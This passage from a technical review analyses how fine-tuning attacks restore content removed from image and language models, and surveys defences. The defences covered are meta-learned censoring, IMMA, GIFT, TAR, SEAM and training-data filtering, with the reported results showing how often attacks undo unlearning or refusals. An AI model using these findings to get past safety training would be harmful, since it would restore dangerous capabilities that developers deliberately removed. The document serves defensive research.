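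The optimal model has also stopped producing nearly everything else. Most of its outputs used to lie between −1 and 1, and now almost none do. The objective does not reward keeping the model's other abilities, so an attacker who wants a useful model has to preserve them separately.

### How much the floor is worth for images

The floor in the worked example is informative because the KL divergence is small. Each additional unit of divergence (a *nat*, since the logarithms are natural) divides the floor by $e \approx 2.7$, and image models use many nats per picture. The flow of Zhai and colleagues was the first to use fewer than 3 bits for each of the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour picture, or roughly 25,000 nats in total. If a model is worse than the best possible one by just 1% of this, or 250 nats, the floor is about $10^{-109}$.

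An attack could thus raise the log-likelihood of its examples by thousands of nats, and the lower bound on $p(\mathcal{X})$ by an enormous factor, yet leave that bound too small to guarantee a noticeable effect. The true mass could be much higher, since a picture counts towards $p(\mathcal{X})$ even if $q$ would rarely produce it. Showing that it is higher requires sampling the model, because the inequality gives only the lower bound.

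Two models can have similar log-likelihoods even though one produces the removed content nearly always and the other only once in a hundred attempts. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a mixture that samples from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats lower than the excellent model's, which is small because the gap between two models can be thousands of nats, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

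### Spikes on the examples

So far the attacker has maximised the average over $q$, but a real attacker has only $N$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and maximises the average over those. A network with unlimited capacity can then make the likelihood of these examples arbitrarily high while putting little probability mass on $\mathcal{X}$.

Let $p_0$ be the released model's density. Keep 99% of it, and spread the remaining 1% over narrow Gaussian spikes of width $\varepsilon$, one on each example:

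$$p_\varepsilon(x) = 0.99\,p_0(x) + \frac{0.01}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_i,\, \varepsilon^2 I).$$

A sufficiently flexible flow can represent this density. At each example, the spike centred there gives

$$\log p_\varepsilon(x_i) \ge \log\frac{0.01}{N} - d\log\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi}\right),$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The mass on $\mathcal{X}$ is never more than $0.01 + 0.99\,p_0(\mathcal{X})$.

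With ten examples in $[4, 5]$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the average log-likelihood of the examples is at least 5.99, compared with about −0.18 under the optimal Gaussian and 0 under $q$ itself. Yet the mass on the interval is only 1.003%. Narrowing the spikes raises the log-likelihood faster in higher dimensions. For a 32-by-32 colour picture, which has 3,072 numbers, halving the spike width adds 2,129 nats.

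The inequality between mass and KL divergence still holds here, but it is now useless because the attacker is fitting a distribution made of $N$ separate points. Such a distribution has no density, so its KL divergence from any smooth model is infinite and the inequality gives a lower bound of $e^{-\infty} = 0$.

Statisticians have long known about such spikes. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces the problem to a 1956 paper by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. It also affects neural networks, even very small ones. In *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Mattei and Frellsen (2018) study models in which a network turns noise into the mean and variance of a Gaussian, from which the model draws its output. They prove that one hidden unit is enough to make the likelihood infinite. In their construction, the model concentrates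 on a single training example. With Gaussian noise, half of its outputs approach exact copies of that example and the rest scatter around it. The density at this example grows so fast that the total likelihood becomes infinite despite the poor fit to all the others.

The remedy in that case is a lower limit on the variance. Mattei and Frellsen prove that this puts an upper limit on the likelihood. Theis and colleagues give another remedy for digital images. Each pixel takes one of 256 values, so a stored picture has a probability instead of a density. If the attacker adds uniform noise exactly wide enough to fill the gaps between those values, the average log-density of the noisy pictures is at most the average log-probability of the stored ones, which cannot exceed zero.

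But neither remedy prevents memorisation. A model that puts 1% of its mass on exact copies of thirty stored pictures gives each a log-probability of $\log(0.01/30) \approx -8$. A model that has learned to produce such pictures without copying them gives each a log-probability thousands or tens of thousands below zero, depending on the picture's size. The likelihood is now finite, but copying still scores far better on the attacker's objective.

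### Thin target sets

More examples don't always help. Many researchers believe that real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, prove that if the data lie exactly on such a surface, a model can achieve arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating probability close to the surface, no matter how wrongly it distributes that probability along the surface.

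The simplest example has two outputs, −1 with probability 30% and 1 with probability 70%. The model is a mixture of two Gaussians. As both Gaussians become narrower, the likelihood goes to infinity, even if the model gives −1 a probability of 80% and 1 a probability of 20%.

The same construction works with little probability mass. If the attacker keeps 99% of the released model and puts 1% in an ever thinner layer around the surface, the log-likelihood of every point on the surface goes to infinity while the mass on the target set stays near 1%. Unlike the spikes, this layer may contain many new pictures. The likelihood here is a misleading measure of how often the model produces the removed content, even if the model has learned that content well.

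### Copies and new outputs

We can state the attacker's goal in terms of probability mass by dividing the target set $\mathcal{X}$ more finely. Let $B$ be the set of outputs close enough to one of the attacker's examples to count as copies. Memorisation raises $p(B)$, while regaining the ability to produce new examples raises $p(\mathcal{X} \setminus B)$, the mass on the rest of the target set.

In the interval example, suppose that any value within 0.001 of one of the ten examples is a copy. The optimal Gaussian puts at least 88% of its mass on new values in the interval. The model with spikes puts about 0.003% there, no more than the released model did. If the attacker gave the spikes 99% of the mass, $p(\mathcal{X})$ would be about 0.99, higher than the Gaussian's, but almost none of it would be on new values.

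One test is to compute the log-likelihood of fresh examples from $q$, which the attacker did not train on. The model with spikes averages about −11.1, as the released model did, because fresh examples almost never fall on a spike. The optimal Gaussian averages −0.18. Fresh examples give an unbiased estimate of the average over $q$, and if the entropy of $q$ is known, they also give an estimate of the floor. The floor also applies to new outputs alone, with $\mathcal{X} \setminus B$ as the target set and $q$ restricted to it.

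This test fails for data that lie exactly on a thin surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) notes that fresh examples lie on the same surface, so their likelihood goes to infinity too.

Looking at the outputs is not a reliable test for memorisation either. A common check is to show each output next to the most similar training picture. Theis and colleagues found that moving a small photograph by two pixels was enough to change which training picture the computer ranked as most similar, so a model that stores slightly altered copies would pass this check.

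A flow with only two parameters cannot put a separate spike of probability on each of ten examples, so it has to generalise. A large network can either generalise or copy the examples, and the objective does not favour generalising, which is the useful solution. If the released network already represents the variety of the removed content, a small change may make all the examples likely at once, including ones the attacker does not have. Otherwise, copying may be the easier way to raise the likelihood.

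### Other kinds of model

For a *conditional* model the attacker has pairs of conditions and outputs, and maximises the average of $\log p(x \mid c)$. In a flow, $F$ takes the condition as an additional input and the two terms stay as they were. The floor holds separately for each condition. It also holds on average, by Jensen's inequality again:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\, p(\mathcal{X} \mid c) \ge \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_c\, \mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c))\big).$$

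This does not apply to conditions outside the attacker's data. A model may produce the removed content only for the captions in the attacker's dataset, or it may also produce it for paraphrases of them.

*Language models* have a likelihood that the attacker can compute exactly, without any determinant. A text $x$ consists of fragments $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c).$$

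The model computes every term on the right when it predicts the next fragment. Texts have probabilities instead of densities, so the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, although the model can still memorise. The KL divergence adds up over fragments, which weakens the floor for long texts. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per fragment comes to 5 nats over 500 fragments, which gives a floor of 0.7%. At 0.1 nats per fragment, the floor is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The true mass may be far larger than the floor, because the same forbidden information can appear in many wordings to which $q$ gives little or no probability.

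For *diffusion models* the exact likelihood is usually too expensive, since it involves an integral over every sequence of noisy pictures that could have led to $x$. The attacker can instead use a bound. Mattei and Frellsen give the general form, in which a computable quantity falls short of the log-likelihood by a KL divergence. In a diffusion model the hidden variables are noisy versions $x_t$ of the example, and each step compares two Gaussians with the same variance. The divergence between those is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Adding up the steps gives

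$$-\log p(x) \le C + \sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise in $x_t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $w_t$ is a weight that comes from the variances, and $C$ does not depend on the network. A network that removes noise well from the attacker's examples therefore gives them a high likelihood. If $U$ is the average of the right-hand side over $q$, then

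$$p(\mathcal{X}) \ge e^{h(q) - U},$$

a lower floor than before but a valid one. Developers often train with other weights than $w_t$, and then a decrease in the training loss need not improve the bound. In Stable Diffusion the model works on compressed pictures, so $\mathcal{X}$ has to stand for the compressed pictures that the decoder turns into unwanted ones.

*GANs* have no likelihood the attacker can compute, as *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) notes. Often they have no density at all. For example, the outputs of the toy generator $G_a$ all lie on a line, even after a successful attack. A line has no area, so almost every point of the target disc has density zero. If $q$ is uniform on the disc, the KL divergence is infinite and the floor is zero, both before and after a successful attack.

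An attacker who fine-tunes a GAN needs some other measure of distance from the examples, and the choice affects which removed content the model produces again. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data that formed several clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit covered all the clusters but also put a lot of probability in the empty space between them. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as GAN training approximately does in theory, gave a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and missed the others. By analogy, an attack on a GAN might restore only a narrow part of the removed content, but restore it well. Kong and Chaudhuri's experiments use GANs for images and a diffusion model for speech, so their formula for flows does not apply directly to any of the models they redacted.

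## The case for making restoration costly

Some researchers think it is enough for the learner to control where the attacker's training starts and how fast it proceeds. They accept that an attacker with the weights, the data and enough time will restore the content. They try to make the attack take more time and data, or to leave the attacker with a poor model.

Henderson and colleagues reached this view after considering the alternatives. Licences only work on people who obey them, and controlled release fails once somebody leaks the weights, as happened with Meta's language model Llama. They therefore wanted "a last layer of defense" in the weights, to work alongside licences and access controls. They expected attackers to learn to overcome some of these techniques.

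Tamirisa and colleagues point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that American tort law expects developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer may therefore be liable if anyone can easily convert its model to a harmful use. A precaution can be reasonable without being unbreakable, so this argument holds even if Kong and Chaudhuri are right.

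The value of making restoration harder depends on how many people want the content. A jealous acquaintance might spend an evening restoring a private person's voice, but probably not a month. Many people want a famous artist's style, and only one of them has to do the work of restoring it and share the result.

### Measuring the attacker's advantage

Henderson and colleagues compare the released model $\theta$ with a model $\theta^r$ of the same design but with random weights. Suppose the attacker has a set $D_n$ of $n$ examples and can use any training procedure $f$ from a set $\mathcal{F}$. If $M$ is the score on the harmful task, the advantage of starting from the released model is

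$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta^r, D_n)).$$

When examples are plentiful, even random weights may eventually reach a good score, and the released model's advantage is the computing it saves:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p),$$

where $C$ is the computing needed to reach a score of $p$. This is the gap between $C_0$ and $C(\theta)$ in the overwriting argument, for a single task. The learner wants both advantages to be zero. They can't be negative if $\mathcal{F}$ includes the option of resetting the weights.

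Their experiment tested only how much data an attacker would need. They took a very small language model and tried to stop it learning to identify a person's gender from a short biography, while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession. Blocking is only useful for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch, so they first had to replace all the pronouns with "they". With the pronouns left in, a randomly initialized model reached over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left the trained model with almost no advantage to remove.

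Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) uses two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, as an attacker would. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the fine-tuned copy ends up worse at that task. After this training, attackers who tried 50 combinations of settings did about as well as they would have starting from random weights. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attack. Simulating 16 updates in the inner loop was enough to bring attackers' performance close to that of the random model, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 updates.

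The outer loop needs a careful definition of "worse", because a classifier that gets every yes-or-no question wrong has a very high loss, yet an attacker could get every question right by flipping its answers. MLAC therefore adjusts the copy's final answers in the attacker's favour before measuring the loss.

### Immunizing an image model

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied the same idea to text-to-image diffusion models. They call it *immunization*: training a model before release so that later fine-tuning on harmful data works badly. Let $L(x, c; \theta, \phi)$ be the noise-prediction loss for a picture $x$ of the unwanted concept $c$, where $\theta$ are the weights the learner will release and $\phi$ are the weights the attacker trains. The two sets may overlap. The inner level is the attack:

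$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(x_{\text{in}}, c; \theta, \phi).$$

The outer level chooses the release that makes the attack end badly:

$$\max_{\theta} L\big(x_{\text{out}}, c; \theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

The learner draws the pictures $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ independently from the same collection. Running the whole attack before every change to $\theta$ would take far too long, so Zheng and Yeh simulate only one update at a time:

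$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \nabla_\phi L(x_{\text{in}}, c; \theta, \phi), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{out}}, c; \theta, \phi).$$

Each simulated attack continues from where the last one stopped, so the simulated attacker improves as the learner trains. The learner edits only the cross-attention layers, where the network combines the prompt with the picture. When Zheng and Yeh left out the simulated attack and only maximised the loss, they ruined the model for other concepts too.

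In the toy generator from earlier, the outer level rewards making the simulated attacker overshoot. The generator's outputs lie on a line at height $a = kb$, the learner releases $b = 0$, and the attacker's examples have an average height of 5. Each of the attacker's updates multiplies the line's distance from 5 by $1 - \eta k^2$. Suppose the learner simulates one update with $\eta = 0.1$ and looks for the $k$ that leaves the line furthest from 5. With $k^2 = 0.01$, the line hardly moves and the distance is 4.995. With $k^2 = 30$, the line overshoots to 15 and the distance is 10, so the outer level selects $k^2 = 30$. This works very well against the simulated attacker, since every further update doubles the distance, but an attacker whose step size is a third as large reaches 5 in a single update.

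The outer level rewards anything that defeats the simulated attack, including tricks that make a slightly different attack easier. Henderson and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the simulated attacker learn its own step size. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) studies such scaling in linear models, which can be analyzed mathematically.

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on models from which Gandikota and colleagues' method had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes or churches. They fine-tuned each model on pictures of the erased object and had a classifier check the results:

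| Average over ten kinds of object | Without IMMA | With IMMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erased object recognised, before the attack | 1.3% | not reported |
| Erased object recognised, after the attack | 45.5% | 2.2% |
| Other objects recognised | 70.6% | 49.3% |

The attack restored parachutes in 91% of pictures without IMMA and in none with it. The highest rate with IMMA was 11.8%, for churches. The effect was smaller for nudity. After the attack, a detector found 60% fewer cases than in the original model's pictures when IMMA was not used, and 80% fewer when it was.

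In tests, IMMA also usually helped stop an attacker from teaching the model something new, such as the appearance of a particular chair. But with one of the three fine-tuning methods, it backfired for two of the ten objects, and the immunized model's pictures were closer to the real object than the unimmunized model's.

These results are for a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so they don't show how many times more fine-tuning an attacker would need to overcome IMMA. The attack that restored the erased objects was also the same kind that the learner had simulated. For two of the other fine-tuning methods, Zheng and Yeh found that immunizing against either one also helped against the other, but they showed this only with sample pictures.

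### Keeping harmless concepts learnable

When IMMA blocked one object, the model lost much of its ability to draw the other nine. In the worst case, immunizing against garbage trucks reduced recognition of the other objects from 63.8% to 25.5%. This is not very surprising, because neither level of the optimization contains a term for other concepts.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, put the harmless concepts into the inner level, in place of the simulated attack:

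$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(x_{\text{safe}}, c_{\text{safe}}; \theta).$$

The outer level then changes only the cross-attention weights $\psi$, which are part of $\theta^*$, to minimise

$$-L(x_{\text{bad}}, c_{\text{bad}}; \theta^*) + \beta \sum_j \|z_j - \epsilon_j\|^2.$$

The first term makes the model bad at removing noise from the unwanted pictures. In the second, $z_j$ is the output of the network's layer $j$ for such a picture and $\epsilon_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance. Abdalla and colleagues include this term because a model can produce poor pictures while its inner layers still hold much information about the concept, which an attacker could reuse. They took this idea from *Representation Noising*, a defence for language models.

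GIFT alternates between updates on harmless and unwanted pictures. Abdalla and colleagues show that an outer update made after an inner one contains an extra term that depends on how the inner update changes the outer gradient. They credit this term with keeping the two goals from conflicting. However, minimising any two losses in turn produces the same term, so the evidence that GIFT preserves harmless concepts has to come from the experiments.

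The tests of GIFT covered 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit images. On the objects, GIFT blocked the attack about as well as IMMA when scored by how well a picture matched its prompt, but somewhat less well when the picture was compared with real photographs of the object. A model with GIFT learned harmless objects nearly as well as an undefended model, and much better than a model with IMMA.

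The Van Gogh results are the most informative because Abdalla and colleagues followed the attack over time. They fine-tuned models on pictures in his style, then prompted them for a cat. A model with ordinary concept erasure could paint a cat in Van Gogh's style after 100 updates. With GIFT, nothing in his style appeared until about update 600, and after that the model produced pictures resembling the attacker's examples instead of cats. In the terms used earlier, the attack on GIFT raised the mass on copies but not on new outputs. This is a gain for the learner, since the attacker already has the pictures being copied.

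Abdalla and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the immunized model on one harmless prompt made it more resistant to explicit images, but they leave the reason to future work. *Patronus* (2025) reports similar success with another defence for image models. The model's images matched explicit prompts poorly throughout the attack.

### Training against many simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues brought the two-level approach to a language model with eight billion weights. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and minimises

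$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

In each round, the learner draws several attacks from a set $\mathcal{A}$, runs them on copies of the model, and measures a loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the attacked copies. A second loss term keeps the model good at ordinary text and keeps its activations on that text close to their initial values.

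To lower the first term, the learner has to know how a change to the released weights would affect the attacked copy. For an attack of one update, $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, the exact gradient is

$$\big(I - \eta \nabla^2 L(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 L$ has a row and a column for every weight, and an attack with many updates involves a product of such matrices. TAR omits them and applies the gradient computed at the attacked copy directly to the released weights.

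Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's own loss, as MLAC does. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the attacker's first few updates, but it then fell and stayed low. Maximising the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text worked better, and eventually kept the attacker from making progress at any point in the simulated attack.

The researchers blocked knowledge of three dangerous subjects, one at a time, and tested each model with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. The attacks typically ran for 500 updates, while the simulated attacks ran for 64.

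| Blocked subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

For comparison, a standard unlearning method lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions to 31.2%, and the same attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR was much less successful at protecting a model's refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

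The figures after attack are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, but a real attacker would use the most effective one. TAR was less reliable against attacks that differed from the simulated ones, and other researchers later overturned some of its results by making small changes to the tests.

### Making the attack ruin the model

Henderson and colleagues used the term "self-destructing" for a model that fails to learn one task. Later researchers use it for a defence under which harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general ability. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes one such defence, called SEAM.

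Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. If the attacker takes a small step $-\eta g_a$, the loss on ordinary examples becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, \|g_a\| \|g_b\| \cos(g_a, g_b).$$

If the cosine between the gradients of the harmful-task loss and the ordinary-task loss is positive, the attack also improves the model's ordinary abilities. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine negative, so that learning harmful answers degrades those abilities. At a cosine of −1, no small update can lower both losses.

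The complete objective has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful examples, so the attacker has to train for longer and does more damage. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that without the refusal term, the model performed close to random guessing. When they removed the cosine term instead, the attack hardly affected the model's general ability.

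For one test they trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others. They scored harmfulness with a classifier and ability with four general tests:

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
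| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the model near chance on some tests. The weakest attack is more of a problem for SEAM because it succeeded by Wang and colleagues' standard, under which a model is compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30. It still produced much less harm than it did in the undefended model.

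The cosine formula describes a small step from the released weights. Both gradients change as the attacker moves away, and they need not stay opposed. Wang and colleagues tested several attackers who tried to preserve the model's ability, such as by mixing harmless examples into the data, and report that SEAM remained effective. They leave stronger attacks of this kind to future work. An attacker who ruins a model still has the original download and can try again with other settings, so self-destruction deters only attackers who would fail at every attempt they have the resources to make.

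### Four ways to represent the attacker

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences for language models and found that the defences' training objectives follow four templates. All four include a loss $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low if the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. $L_{\text{ord}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful examples.

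| Template | What the learner minimises | Assumption about the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable region | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{ord}}(\theta)$ | Makes only changes that lie in $\Delta$ |
| Removal of harmful information | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | Depends on features present at release |
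| Simulated attack | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ are the weights after a simulated attack on $\theta$ | Trains much like the simulation, for about as long |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | Cannot separate harmful progress from general damage |

To get a stable region, a learner looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ in a set $\Delta$ of small changes to the model's weights or activations, and trains the model to keep refusing despite it. One method, LoX, gets a similar effect without further training by exaggerating the main changes that safety training made to the weights.

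The term $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces. *Representation Noising* is an example of this approach. GIFT applies the same approach to images, raising the loss on unwanted examples, making activations noisier and including a term for harmless examples.

When the learner simulates an attack, the penalty $R$ specifies how the attacked model should behave. In MLAC and TAR, the attacked model should still perform poorly on the harmful task. In CTRAP, it should perform poorly on everything, and the learner trains it to answer ordinary messages by repeating the same error word. IMMA also simulates an attack, but it lacks $L_{\text{align}}$ and so does not protect other concepts.

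The term $L_{\text{couple}}$ links improvement on harmful examples to worse performance on ordinary ones. SEAM does this through the gradients, while SDD does it through the training data, by teaching the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. To get harmful answers, the attacker has to undo this training, and undoing it is meant to damage the model's ability to follow instructions too.

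The boundaries between the templates are loose. Zloczower and colleagues list the AntiDote method under stable regions, for example, but discuss it as a simulated attack. Their main point, which doesn't depend on these boundaries, is that each objective assumes a limited attacker, and nothing holds real attackers to those limits once the weights are public. With enough training, they move the model out of the stable region or continue past the length of the simulated attack.

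The impossibility argument is a strong objection to claims that restoration can be prevented. Defenders who only want to make restoration harder already accept that protection eventually fails, and they care about how long it lasts. When Zloczower and colleagues trained 72 defended models for longer, all of them ended up more harmful than at release, but some took longer than others or lost ability during the training.

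### What the learner pays

According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, the learner must keep the model useful and needs a defence that also works on harmful data not used in training. The paper treats harmless fine-tuning as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from attackers. But the ability to fine-tune is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

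TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points when it blocked one subject at a time. The TAR version that protected refusals scored 6.3 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 8.1 for the original model. SEAM did much less damage by its makers' own measurements, losing less than one point on general tests.

Immunization can weaken harmless fine-tuning. Abdalla and colleagues found that a model immunized with IMMA against explicit images was worse at learning anything. Wang and colleagues report almost no such effect for SEAM. For example, after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, a model defended with SEAM solved 17.3% of them, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a newer defence, BECON, and finds that stronger resistance comes with lower overall performance. It describes BECON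 as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

Most of these methods need examples, collected in advance, of what the learner wants to block. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which uses are harmful, and that collecting the examples can be dangerous or distressing. For some subjects, representative examples may be hard to find. SEAM's results on new categories of harmful request suggest that the learner's examples need not cover everything, at least when the missing items resemble the ones included.

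Image models may need longer lists of blocked concepts, because protecting Van Gogh's style does little to protect Monet's. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, tried to block several concepts at once. They simulated a separate attack for each concept, merged the attacked models into one, and changed the released weights to raise the merged model's loss on all the concepts. This usually worked better than simple extensions of IMMA, but their experiments on restoring erased concepts blocked only two or three at a time. A company that wanted to protect living artists would have thousands to block.

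## The case for never training on the content

The defences in the previous section all start from a model that has learned the unwanted content. A developer could instead leave that content out of the training data. A model never trained on the content has no hidden ability for fine-tuning to uncover, so the attacker has to teach the model that content from the beginning.

Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, gave a strong version of this argument in a University of Oxford news item. He said that a model trained without the unwanted knowledge "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The argument supports something weaker. Let $C_{\mathcal{X}}$ be the lowest cost of teaching the content to a model that has learned everything else. If the learner filters the data perfectly, then

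$$C(\theta) = C_{\mathcal{X}} \le C_0.$$

Filtering is better than hiding, because an attacker can restore content that an edit has only hidden with effort below $C_{\mathcal{X}}$. But the filtered model still has its general ability, which accounts for most of $C_0$, so the attacker doesn't have to train that. The size of $C_{\mathcal{X}}$ depends on how much there is to teach and how hard the examples are to find.

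### Filtering a language model's training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on biology related to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on related science. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), some with filtering and some without.

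O'Brien and colleagues' filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the unwanted subjects. It flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. In tests on labelled documents, this rule flagged 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The researchers set it to reject anything with more than about a 1% estimated chance of being unwanted. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

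The "strong" filter removes every suspect document without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the main training data, or about 34.5 million documents. The "weak" filter treats the main data the same way but uses the classifier on the data for the last part of training, which contains more science.

Always picking the longest answer in this benchmark scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can score above chance without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models could all answer them without seeing the question. They also used a second test, in which the model sees each of the four options separately and the software compares the probabilities the model gives them; guessing scores 25% on this test too.

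| Training data | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they could not compare the options, and lost little or no general knowledge. They might have done badly only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 such questions, after removing those with suspect terms. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

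### The attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the unwanted subjects, for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies they list had gone beyond 3,000 updates. Contrary to Casper's wording, the filtered models' scores could rise during the attack, but they stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

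For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues edited the unfiltered model with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes unwanted text. Before any attack, circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse when the options were scored separately. They report that filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as existing edits did. They did not test TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate.

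The best evidence for the argument comes from harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, so the model must have still contained them.

Ten thousand updates is still a short attack. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in training, and one graphics processor would take about nine hours to process them at the speed of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred updates can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect data to be harder to get, since the makers of the benchmark and its accompanying collections of papers spent over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material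 would take more expertise. They don't know how the effort put into a dataset relates to the success of an attack that uses it. This obstacle also depends on the subject, since examples of a famous painter's style are easy to find.

### Where filtering does not help

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another language model, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the passage in this way. The combination was also the most resistant overall, but no model withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the passage.

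At the time, O'Brien and colleagues thought this mattered little, because an attacker who can find the passage can also read it. O'Brien has since changed his mind. O'Brien (2026) writes on the forum LessWrong that he knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from the models that run his experiments, so a capable model may add a lot even for someone who has the documents. He now calls filtering alone "insufficient" for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture".

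Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part removes the knowledge. They also suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering is a poor defence for much of what learners want to remove.

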